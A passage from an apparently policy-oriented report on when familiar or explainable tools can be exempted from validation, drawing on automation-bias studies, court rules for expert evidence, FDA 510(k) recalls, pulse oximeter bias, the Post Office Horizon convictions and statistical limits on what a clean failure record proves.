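| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. That is too strong for the full reasoning, which made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. But an exemption from validation depends on users rejecting wrong answers, and only the two-sided arguments noticeably improved that. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and with about 200 judgments per group, even the gap between 54% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

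Both of these studies recruited members of the public online, and experts may do better at their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four that did not find bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three others that used experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias. The mammogram experiment is a strong counterexample, but the survey is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to hospitals.

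People also check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying an output is easy compared with solving the task alone. By that standard, the product of 83 and 97 would be easy to verify, but many medical recommendations would not.

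This is a problem for the distinction between FDA's cancer and depression programs, because reading full clinical study reports is slow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews studies of people who used language models to look for information. Explanations and links to sources sometimes reduced over-reliance, but few people inspected the evidence behind the links. Doctors may be more diligent, but that needs testing.

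Users can also get worse results by overruling a good tool. In the first apartment experiment, people would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the formula's price. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

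A rule-maker can measure both kinds of mistake by planting known errors among a tool's outputs, then counting how many of them users catch and how many correct outputs users reject. The tool in the earlier example makes 10 errors in 10,000 uses. If users caught half of them, five would get through, whereas validation for the same $20,000 would have left two. If each error does $50,000 of harm, the three extra errors would do $150,000 of harm.

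Such a test is itself a validation study of the tool and its users together. Exempting tools because users can check their output therefore saves money only if one study can cover many similar tools, or if checking is so easy that nobody needs a study.

### Explanation or testing in court

A defendant's lawyer has a stronger motive to look for faults than a busy doctor, so transparency may be more useful in a courtroom than in a clinic. US federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, they can consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it, and what standards govern its use. Legal scholars disagree about whether a method that nobody can explain could ever be ruled reliable.

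In *Machines Like Me*, Jurs and DeVito (2024) argue that a system's method must be transparent. *Daubert* requires judges to assess methods, not conclusions, and a judge who sees only a neural network's answer has no method to assess. Jurs and DeVito want an explanation that reasonably represents what the system did, that the listener can understand, and that is detailed enough to justify the output. Their 2025 article turns this into a three-tier rule. Courts would treat transparent instruments as they do now, admit evidence from proprietary systems only after seeing the code and data, and exclude evidence from systems that are opaque by nature, including many neural networks.

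One of their examples is a program that learned to tell huskies from wolves in photographs by looking for snow, which happened to be common in the pictures of one animal and not the other. The program would have scored well on more tests with similar pictures, but a faithful explanation of its decisions would have exposed the mistake.

Feigenson and Carney (2025), in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, use the same three-part standard for explanations and agree that generative AI is unlikely to meet it fully. But they would accept independent testing instead if it showed that a system's results were accurate and repeatable. They borrow a comparison between two experimental aircraft from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. One has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe. Most people would presumably rather board the other, which has no guaranteed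 explanation but has completed 100 flights safely and been carefully maintained.

The history that DeVito and Jurs recount supports Feigenson and Carney. DeVito and Jurs warn that AI could repeat the damage done by bite-mark and hair comparison, which courts accepted for decades and researchers later found to lack scientific support. Examiners in those fields could describe what they compared and why they saw a match, but they lacked good test evidence that such matches pointed to the right person, so an explanation that sounded reasonable could hide a high error rate.

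The husky example is still a serious objection, because a test can leave out the same cases as the training data. Testers could have caught the mistake with pictures of both animals on grass, but only if they had thought to use them. Explanations are therefore a good source of ideas for tests, even where a court relies on tests to decide whether to admit the evidence.

The disagreement made little difference to most generative AI in 2025. Feigenson and Carney wrote that tests good enough for *Daubert* did not yet appear to exist for such models. They thought that without such tests, courts should probably exclude the evidence even if someone could explain the system. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts federal rules for US courts, printed excerpts from both articles in its papers for May 2026, alongside a draft note that would let validation studies make up for a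 missing explanation.

For DNA mixtures, most courts have accepted validation studies in place of an explanation. DeVito and Jurs object that courts have relied on the developers' own studies. *When Disciplines Disagree* reports that when computer scientists and forensic scientists disagree about whether a program is trustworthy, courts overwhelmingly side with the forensic scientists, even on technical questions about software. Feigenson and Carney's argument justifies neither practice, because it depends on tests by people independent of the developer. A rule that accepts testing in place of an explanation should therefore specify who may do the testing.

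## Deciding how much long use should count

People rarely ask for an explanation or a test of a tool they have used for years. Long use can mislead, though. Courts kept accepting bite-mark comparison for decades largely because earlier courts had accepted it. Long use is still a common reason for an exemption. The European Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some systems partly because people have used them "in consolidated manner for many years", and US judges can accept well-established facts without proof, which is called taking judicial notice.

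There are good reasons to trust a familiar tool. Wide use amounts to a very large trial. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a study of 1,000 uses will probably miss it, but 10 million uses should produce about 1,000 failures. Users also learn where a tool goes wrong. Nurses know that a pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen from a patient's finger, works poorly on cold hands because they see the reading flicker or disappear.

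Both reasons depend on somebody noticing. The number of failures that end up in a tool's record is roughly

*uses × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those reported.*

The tool in the earlier cost example made 10 errors in 10,000 uses. If its wrong answers look plausible, users might notice one in ten and report half of those. The expected number of reports is then 0.5, so the record could easily be empty. It would also be empty for a perfect tool, or for one that made 1,000 errors nobody could see. Statisticians can calculate what a record of failure-free use proves only if the record is complete, because they can't recover failures that nobody saw.

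### Medical devices that resemble earlier ones

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market because they resemble older ones. The premarket notification from which FDA exempted thermometers is also called a 510(k), after a section of the law. In it, the manufacturer names one or more predicates, which are devices already legally on sale, and argues that its own device is "substantially equivalent" to them. The new device must have the same intended use, and if its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective. Once FDA clears the device, other manufacturers can use it as a predicate.

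A chain of such comparisons can start from a product with no public evidence behind it. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces the predicates of meshes that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before the present system began in 1976, has 183 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and FDA's website had no clinical data on any of them. Summaries for three of the eleven mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details or results. The manufacturers may have done more than they published, but surgeons had no way to find out.

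Manufacturers may also cite a predicate that has had a Class I recall, FDA's most serious kind, which is for devices with a high probability of causing death or serious harm. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examines 156 devices that came through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall.

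That share means little without knowing how common such predicates are, so the researchers also used matched controls. Devices cleared through a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers many more devices, 35,176 cleared from 2003 to 2018, and includes less serious recalls. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the devices had a recall. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. The estimate is uncertain (2.8 to 15.8 points) because fewer than 1% of devices had predicates with that many ongoing recalls.

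The second study also contains some evidence for familiarity. Among otherwise similar devices, those whose newest predicate was one standard deviation older had a recall probability 0.8 percentage points lower. The effect is small and may only mean that old predicates are common for products that hardly change. Devices with more predicates had more recalls, perhaps because a device that combines features of several older ones is not much like any of them.

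Neither study can show that relying on a recalled predicate causes later failures. The two devices may share a faulty design, or they may belong to a type that often fails. Either way, a recalled predicate is a reason to check the newer device more closely. A predicate without a serious recall is less informative, because 71 of the 127 devices with a serious recall had no predicate with one.

The 510(k) route has a reasonable defence, because it lets new variations of a device reach the market more quickly, as Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) notes, and serious failures are rare. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% for devices cleared through a 510(k) and 5.8% for devices that went through premarket approval, FDA's stricter route. The stricter route takes riskier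 devices, so these figures do not show which review works better. If the 6.4-fold ratio applied to a base rate of 0.9%, about 6% of devices with a recalled predicate would have a serious recall, and full trials for all of these devices would mostly find nothing.

Full trials also miss many problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research on high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the previous decade. More than a third had serious recalls, and the researchers found no major characteristics that consistently distinguished the recalled devices.

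Some testing seems to help, however. Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States enter through the 510(k) route, which does not require manufacturers to test them prospectively on people. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* reports that devices without prospective validation were more likely to be recalled. Careful manufacturers may both validate more and make better devices, so this doesn't prove that validation prevented recalls. But it suggests that resemblance to an earlier product is a poor substitute for testing the new one.

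FDA has tried to make manufacturers choose better predicates. In 2018 it talked about retiring older ones, but it moved away from the idea after public comments, according to MedTech Dive. That was probably wise, since older predicates were associated with slightly fewer recalls. The agency's 2023 draft, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, focuses on the predicate's record instead. Covington's *Concerns for 510(k) Sponsors After FDA Proposes Major Shift* (2023) summarises a good predicate as one that went through well-established tests, still performs as expected, and has no unresolved safety problem or design-related recall.

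Manufacturers would not have to follow the advice even if FDA finalised it. Abbott, a large device maker, asked FDA to withdraw the draft, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list of plans from FDA's device centre, included the draft only among documents "under construction".

### An instrument that missed low oxygen in darker skin

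Pulse oximeters for medical use also take the 510(k) route. The clip shines red and infrared light through a finger and measures how much of each gets through. Blood absorbs the two differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the device can convert the ratio into an estimate of oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Manufacturers base the conversion on measurements from volunteers whose blood they have also tested directly. Skin pigment absorbs light too, and a conversion that works for pale skin can give readings that are too high for dark skin.

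In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how often this hid a dangerous shortage of oxygen. They took hospital records in which a patient had an oximeter reading and a blood test within ten minutes of each other, and looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which would reassure most doctors. The researchers counted how often the blood test showed a true saturation below 88%:

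| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| One university hospital | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care units in 178 hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

The records covered only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test, so the rates may not hold for everyone who wears an oximeter. But the gap between the groups was about threefold in both datasets.

Users were unlikely to notice the problem in everyday work. Unlike cold fingers, dark skin produces a steady, plausible reading, and a reassuring reading gives the doctor less reason to order the blood test that would expose the error. A doctor who saw one discrepancy could put it down to chance. The pattern became clear only when somebody compared thousands of paired readings that hospitals already had on file.

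Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who write that the first reports of pulse oximeters performing poorly in darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago. The oximeter was also a validated tool. FDA expected manufacturers to confirm its accuracy in people, and in 2013 it recommended testing at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin (or 15% of the group, whichever was more), but two volunteers are far too few to measure a bias that varies from person to person.

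Many manufacturers may not have done even that. Researchers at Johns Hopkins looked for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour in the summaries that FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter. According to Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters for Skin Tone Bias*, 4.1% of the summaries from before the 2013 guidance contained at least one of the terms, compared with 25% of those since 2016. A manufacturer could have tested a mixed group without mentioning it in the summary, but buyers would have had no way to know.

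The bias also affects other uses of the instrument. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea by counting pauses in breathing that come with a fall in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which this method detected about 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow measurements in Black participants than in white ones. The Black participants' apnoea could therefore look milder than it was.

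FDA first warned about the problem in 2021, as Healthcare Dive recounts, and published a new draft of its guidance in January 2025. The draft recommends testing the device on at least 150 people across the range of skin tones and stating on the label whether it performs comparably for all of them. FDA expects some existing oximeters to pass without a redesign and plans to review their new labels within 30 days. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalising it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming year.

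### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England have long presumed that mechanical instruments such as watches, speedometers and traffic lights were working properly unless there was evidence that they were not. Since 2000 they have presumed the same of computers. The Post Office relied on this presumption when it prosecuted subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run its local branches, over shortfalls that existed only in its accounting software, Horizon.

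Parliament had earlier taken the opposite approach. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Commission reasoned partly that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from someone entering the wrong data. If that were true, long experience with computers would be good evidence that they can be trusted.

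When the Post Office's Horizon software showed more cash than a branch held, the subpostmaster saw a shortfall, and nothing on the screen showed whether the cause was a software fault, a theft or a typing mistake. Many subpostmasters complained, and they later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. Users were reporting errors, but the Post Office did not treat their reports as evidence against the software.

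The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. It counts only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996. The rise from about 8 a year to more than 50 should have prompted an investigation, but anyone who already trusted the software could conclude that it was detecting theft. The High Court found in 2019 that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

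A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the Ministry, once there is evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get that evidence, and in these cases the Post Office and its supplier controlled access. In February 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords said that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records.

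Horizon was new in most branches when the presumption took effect, so the courts were relying on their familiarity with machines in general. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained in a speech that the system "was classed as a mechanical machine" (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). People can soon detect a slow watch by comparing it with other watches, but a branch had no second set of accounts to compare with Horizon's.

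Bringing back section 69, as one amendment proposed in February 2026, might not have helped much. A requirement to show that a computer works is weak if a witness can meet it by saying that the computer has always seemed fine. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 1993 that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could give the required evidence about them. Section 69 was also in force when the Post Office prosecuted people over Capture, a faulty program that some branches used before Horizon.

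Another amendment, which the Lords debated on 10 March 2026 and its sponsor withdrew, would have abolished the presumption. A court could have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably do so, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's record of the debate shows that supporters expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants would make their case under any new process without proper access to the system.

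The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with interested peers. Members also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The concern is fair, since computer output appears in huge numbers of routine prosecutions, such as those for driving offences. But the withdrawn amendment would have required proof only when someone had reasonable grounds for a challenge. Lord Arbuthnot also told the Lords that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts continue to function.

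The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, came into force on 5 October but did not change the part of the rules on hearsay, where the committee's draft would most naturally belong.

Any reform will also have to define which computers it covers. In 2025 the Ministry suggested covering evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device "merely" captures or records. It put breathalysers in the second group, with photographs and text messages. But a breathalyser calculates the amount of alcohol from a sensor's signal, so it generates its result as much as Horizon did. A better reason to treat it more leniently is that the machines British police use to produce evidence test themselves on a gas of known alcohol content before and after testing a suspect's breath, so many faults would show up immediately.

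### When long use should count

Long use is a good reason for an exemption only if users would have noticed the errors, their reports reached someone who counted them, and they used the tool in the same way as the people the exemption would cover. The oximeter fails the first condition because users would notice errors caused by cold hands but not those caused by dark skin. Horizon fails the second because nobody counted its users' error reports. A new medical device often fails the third because the experience comes from people using its predicate, the earlier device it was compared with to get clearance.

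Whoever writes the exemption can check each condition with fairly little effort. For the first, they can ask what a wrong output would look like and what the user would compare it with. If there is no good answer, they can compare a sample of past outputs with an independent measurement, as Sjoding and colleagues did. For the second, they can ask to see the complaints. Having none is reassuring only if people knew where to complain and whoever received the complaints had no reason to dismiss them. For the third, they need to know who has used the tool, on what and for which decisions, and whether anyone has changed it since.

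Suppose a company has calculated its wages with the same spreadsheet for ten years and wants to exempt it from validation. Employees check their payslips and complain about mistakes to the payroll office, which logs every complaint, so a short log is good evidence that underpayments are rare. It is weaker evidence about overpayments, which fewer people complain about, and hardly any evidence about pension contributions, which few employees check before they retire. The company could reasonably skip further checks for underpayment in take-home pay, but recalculate a sample of pension contributions by hand. If it then hires staff in a country with different taxes, the ten years of use won't show whether the spreadsheet calculates their wages correctly.

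## Working out what a clean record proves

Suppose the company in the payroll example has 250 employees, so its spreadsheet has calculated 30,000 monthly payslips in ten years, and nobody has ever found an underpayment. Statisticians can use a record like this to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. The arithmetic is easy, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for real records.

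### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a tool fails in any one use. If one use doesn't affect another, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier a long clean record would have to be. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance, so the largest value they cannot reject satisfies

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.*

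The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the answer is close to *p* = 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean uses, so the company's 30,000 payslips are just enough. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives the 46,000 tests mentioned earlier for smart devices in nuclear plants.

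One failure does not rule out the claim, but supporting it then takes more uses. The same method, applied to the chance of no more than one failure, gives about 47,400 uses for a rate below 1 in 10,000. With two failures, it gives about 63,000. These figures assume that nobody repairs the tool after a failure, since a repaired tool may behave differently.

The 95% is the chance that a spreadsheet that got exactly 1 payslip in 10,000 wrong would show at least one error in a record this long, not the probability that this spreadsheet is good enough. Such a spreadsheet would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. If a company had 100 like it and exempted every one with a clean record, it would exempt about five.

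### When the count overstates the evidence

The rule assumes that the uses are independent, that nobody has changed the tool, that future inputs will come in the same mix as past ones, and that somebody detects every failure. The payroll record might break any of these assumptions, and the effect can be large:

| What is true of the 30,000 clean payslips | Uses that count | Error rate they support |
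|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Employees notice and report only one underpayment in five | 6,000 | Below 1 in 2,000 |
| Somebody changed the formulas a year ago | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Each employee's calculation is the same every month | 250 | Below 1 in 83 |

The second row requires an estimate of how many errors people report, which the company could get by planting known errors. The last row is an extreme case of dependence between uses, but mild dependence can also matter. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

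An accurate limit on the error rate can stop applying when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 1% of payslips include overtime, and the spreadsheet gets 1 in 100 of those wrong and all the others right. Its overall error rate is 1 in 10,000. If the company then starts paying overtime to half its staff, the rate rises to 1 in 200, even though the spreadsheet hasn't changed.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the past and future mixes of inputs must be identical, because even a single new input can matter. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating record would not usually include that mode. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new plant, the software will fail there despite its clean record.

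They also describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A record of use in places with good reception could not have revealed this dependence.

Requiring identical inputs would make almost every record useless, so a more practical approach is to limit how much of the future use is new. If at most 1 use in 100,000 will be of a kind missing from the record, and the rest will come in the same proportions as before, the new kinds can add at most 1 in 100,000 to the failure rate, even if the tool fails on all of them. The assessor still has to justify that figure, and as the GPS case shows, people may not know which conditions matter.

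### Failures too rare to measure

Even a perfect record has limited value if the tolerable failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 computers running for about 340 years.

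Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and revise it in the light of evidence. If the observer starts with no useful belief about the failure rate and sees *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t₀ / (t₀ + t).*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An observer would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure to expect an even chance of the system lasting another billion.

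Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

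A backup program written by a different team helps less than one might expect, because both teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. The developer's past successes are also weak evidence. If all *n* of a developer's earlier products met the target, an observer with no other information should estimate a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes out of ten, the chance of missing the target is still 1 in 12.

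Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such a claim. They cite British nuclear guidance that already limited claims for safety-critical software to 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the same figure as ONR's current limit for a single system.

### Adding other evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a tool besides its record. For example, engineers may have proved that part of the code meets its specification, or tested one module completely. A Bayesian analysis can include such evidence in the prior belief, but an optimistic assessor could choose a prior that gives the answer they want.

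Conservative Bayesian inference is designed to prevent this. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable result.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a tool fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and has no view about the other 10%. The least favourable prior puts that 10% just above the target of 1 in 10,000, where clean uses take longest to rule it out. After *n* clean uses, the assessor's confidence that the tool meets the target is at least

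*0.9(1 − a)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − a)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ],*

where *a* is 1 in 100,000 and *b* is 1 in 10,000. This reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean uses, compared with 29,956 under the rule of three. But if the assessor were only 50% sure at the start, it would take about 32,700, so weak prior evidence saves nothing.

Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults and then sees a clean record, the chance of a failure over an equally long further period is at most 2.6%, far below Littlewood and Strigini's even chance.

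The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would require eight earlier products, all known to have met the same standard. Showing that even one of them failed less than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 clean uses. The method therefore works best for small programs that engineers can prove correct or test almost completely. For a large program, it mostly shows how much of the confidence came from the assessor's initial judgment.

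*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* rejects the statistical evaluation of software, arguing that it rests on unwarranted assumptions and gives overly optimistic results. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the critics' examples break the conditions the mathematics requires. Both sides can agree that a clean record proves little when those conditions aren't met, so an assessor should ask for evidence of the conditions as well as the record itself.

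### "Proven in use" and software updates

IEC 61508, the safety standard for industrial electronics, lets manufacturers reuse some software they did not develop under its rules if they can show it is "proven in use". The 2010 edition required the new use to be "sufficiently similar" to the old one. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a supplement on reusing software, is much stricter and allows the claim only for the lower two of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

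The manufacturer must document every combination of inputs, sequence of functions and timing that will occur in the new use, and show that each occurred with the same relative frequency in the old one. The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical in both uses. The manufacturer must also analyse and test the software together with the hardware that will run it.

A plant operator who wants to rely on a familiar instrument also needs good records. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum, including hours of use, firmware version history and a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. It calls the standard's requirements "very demanding" and warns users to read them closely before choosing this route.

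IEC's 2025 draft for a third edition of the software part, which has the same title, includes the 2016 rules and adds requirements for the two higher levels. Part 7 of the standard will get a rewritten annex on proven-in-use claims. Voting closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented example to show why "sufficiently similar" was too loose. A company has sold 100 temperature sensors that have run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, that record supports the lowest integrity level, which allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The company then has to replace some chips that have been discontinued. The chip maker has good evidence that the new ones carry out every instruction exactly as the old ones did.

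A new customer installs the sensor in a plant where extreme heat is routine. In the earlier plants, such heat occurred only when something went wrong, and the operators then shut everything down, which reset the software. The new chips raise more error conditions in the heat. The software can log four simultaneous errors only twice before it runs out of space, so it crashes about every two weeks.

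The company fixes the logging and releases a new version, but the half-million hours were recorded on the old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that confidence in a fix comes from running the software for a long time without a failure. At 1,000 uses a day, a tool needs a month without a failure on one version to support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000, so a supplier who releases updates every week could never support that claim.

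Discarding the whole record after every small change would be wasteful, though. If an update changes only the logging and engineers can show that it cannot affect the temperature calculation, the hours of operation before the update are still some evidence about the calculation. Nuclear regulators take a similar approach to the standard hardware and software that suppliers use to build control systems. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) requires an impact analysis of every change to decide how much of the qualification work to repeat.

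At the end of Ladkin's story, the careful company tells a customer who needs the next integrity level that it lacks the 3 million hours required. The customer buys instead from a competitor that keeps far fewer logs and qualifies its product on its development process. A rule that relies on failure records can therefore disadvantage the companies that keep the best records, unless it requires the same quality of record from everyone.

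### What the recall data on AI medical devices can show

Public incident databases are much weaker evidence than the sensor company's logs. They usually count failures but not uses, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Reporting is also partly voluntary. Manufacturers must report certain problems to MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device incidents, but doctors don't have to.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked up 950 AI-enabled devices in FDA's recall database for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

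Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, though the recall entries came from the FDA's own database. The study included only validation that companies had made public, and it missed software updates that fixed a fault but were not labelled as recalls.

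Later work makes the link with validation look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall by August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

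The raw recall rate was three times as high without a study, but most of the gap disappeared after adjustment for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the model put the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide, overlapping uncertainty ranges. Where the information was missing, the rate of recall over time was 1.39 times as high, but the data were also compatible with no difference (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52).

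Whether the device included hardware mattered more. Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone (1.92 to 10.66). Hardware adds parts that can break, so comparisons that ignore it can overstate how much validation helps.

The study also shows that an empty incident record means little. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in either MAUDE or a database of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Half of the recalls came more than 15 months after authorisation, so a clean first year would not have been very reassuring.

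Without counts of use, it is also difficult to compare manufacturers. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be partly responsible. But public companies may also sell more units, so each device has more chances to fail and more users who might notice. Knowing the number of recalls per 10,000 uses would help distinguish between these explanations.

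People can also record a tool's failure as the operator's mistake. Ren and colleagues studied reports on recalled devices and found that the most common category of problem, covering 12 of the 43, was "usage", meaning that people used a device in ways its manufacturer did not expect. The label doesn't show whether the manufacturer's expectation was reasonable. A device that trained staff regularly misuse in an ordinary clinic has a problem that validation should have found. Anyone who removes "user error" from a record before calculating the failure rate is likely to underestimate that rate.

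### When a bad record should end an exemption

Undermining a claim about a low failure rate takes far less evidence than supporting one. A tool that fails once in 10,000 uses has less than a 5% chance of failing in its first 500, so one failure that early is about as strong a reason to doubt the claim as 29,956 clean uses are to believe it. But an agency that watches 100 such tools should expect about five to fail that early by chance, so it makes sense to investigate a failure before ending an exemption.

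The investigation also has to establish whether the problem affects one product or its whole class. Suppose 20 exempt products have each had 10,000 uses, with 20 failures in total. If all 20 failures come from one product, it fails about once in 500 uses, while the other 19 have had 190,000 uses without a failure, enough to support an average failure rate below 1 in 63,000. Ending the exemption for that product leaves the class with a better record than before. If each product has failed once, no product stands out, and the agency has to decide whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the class.

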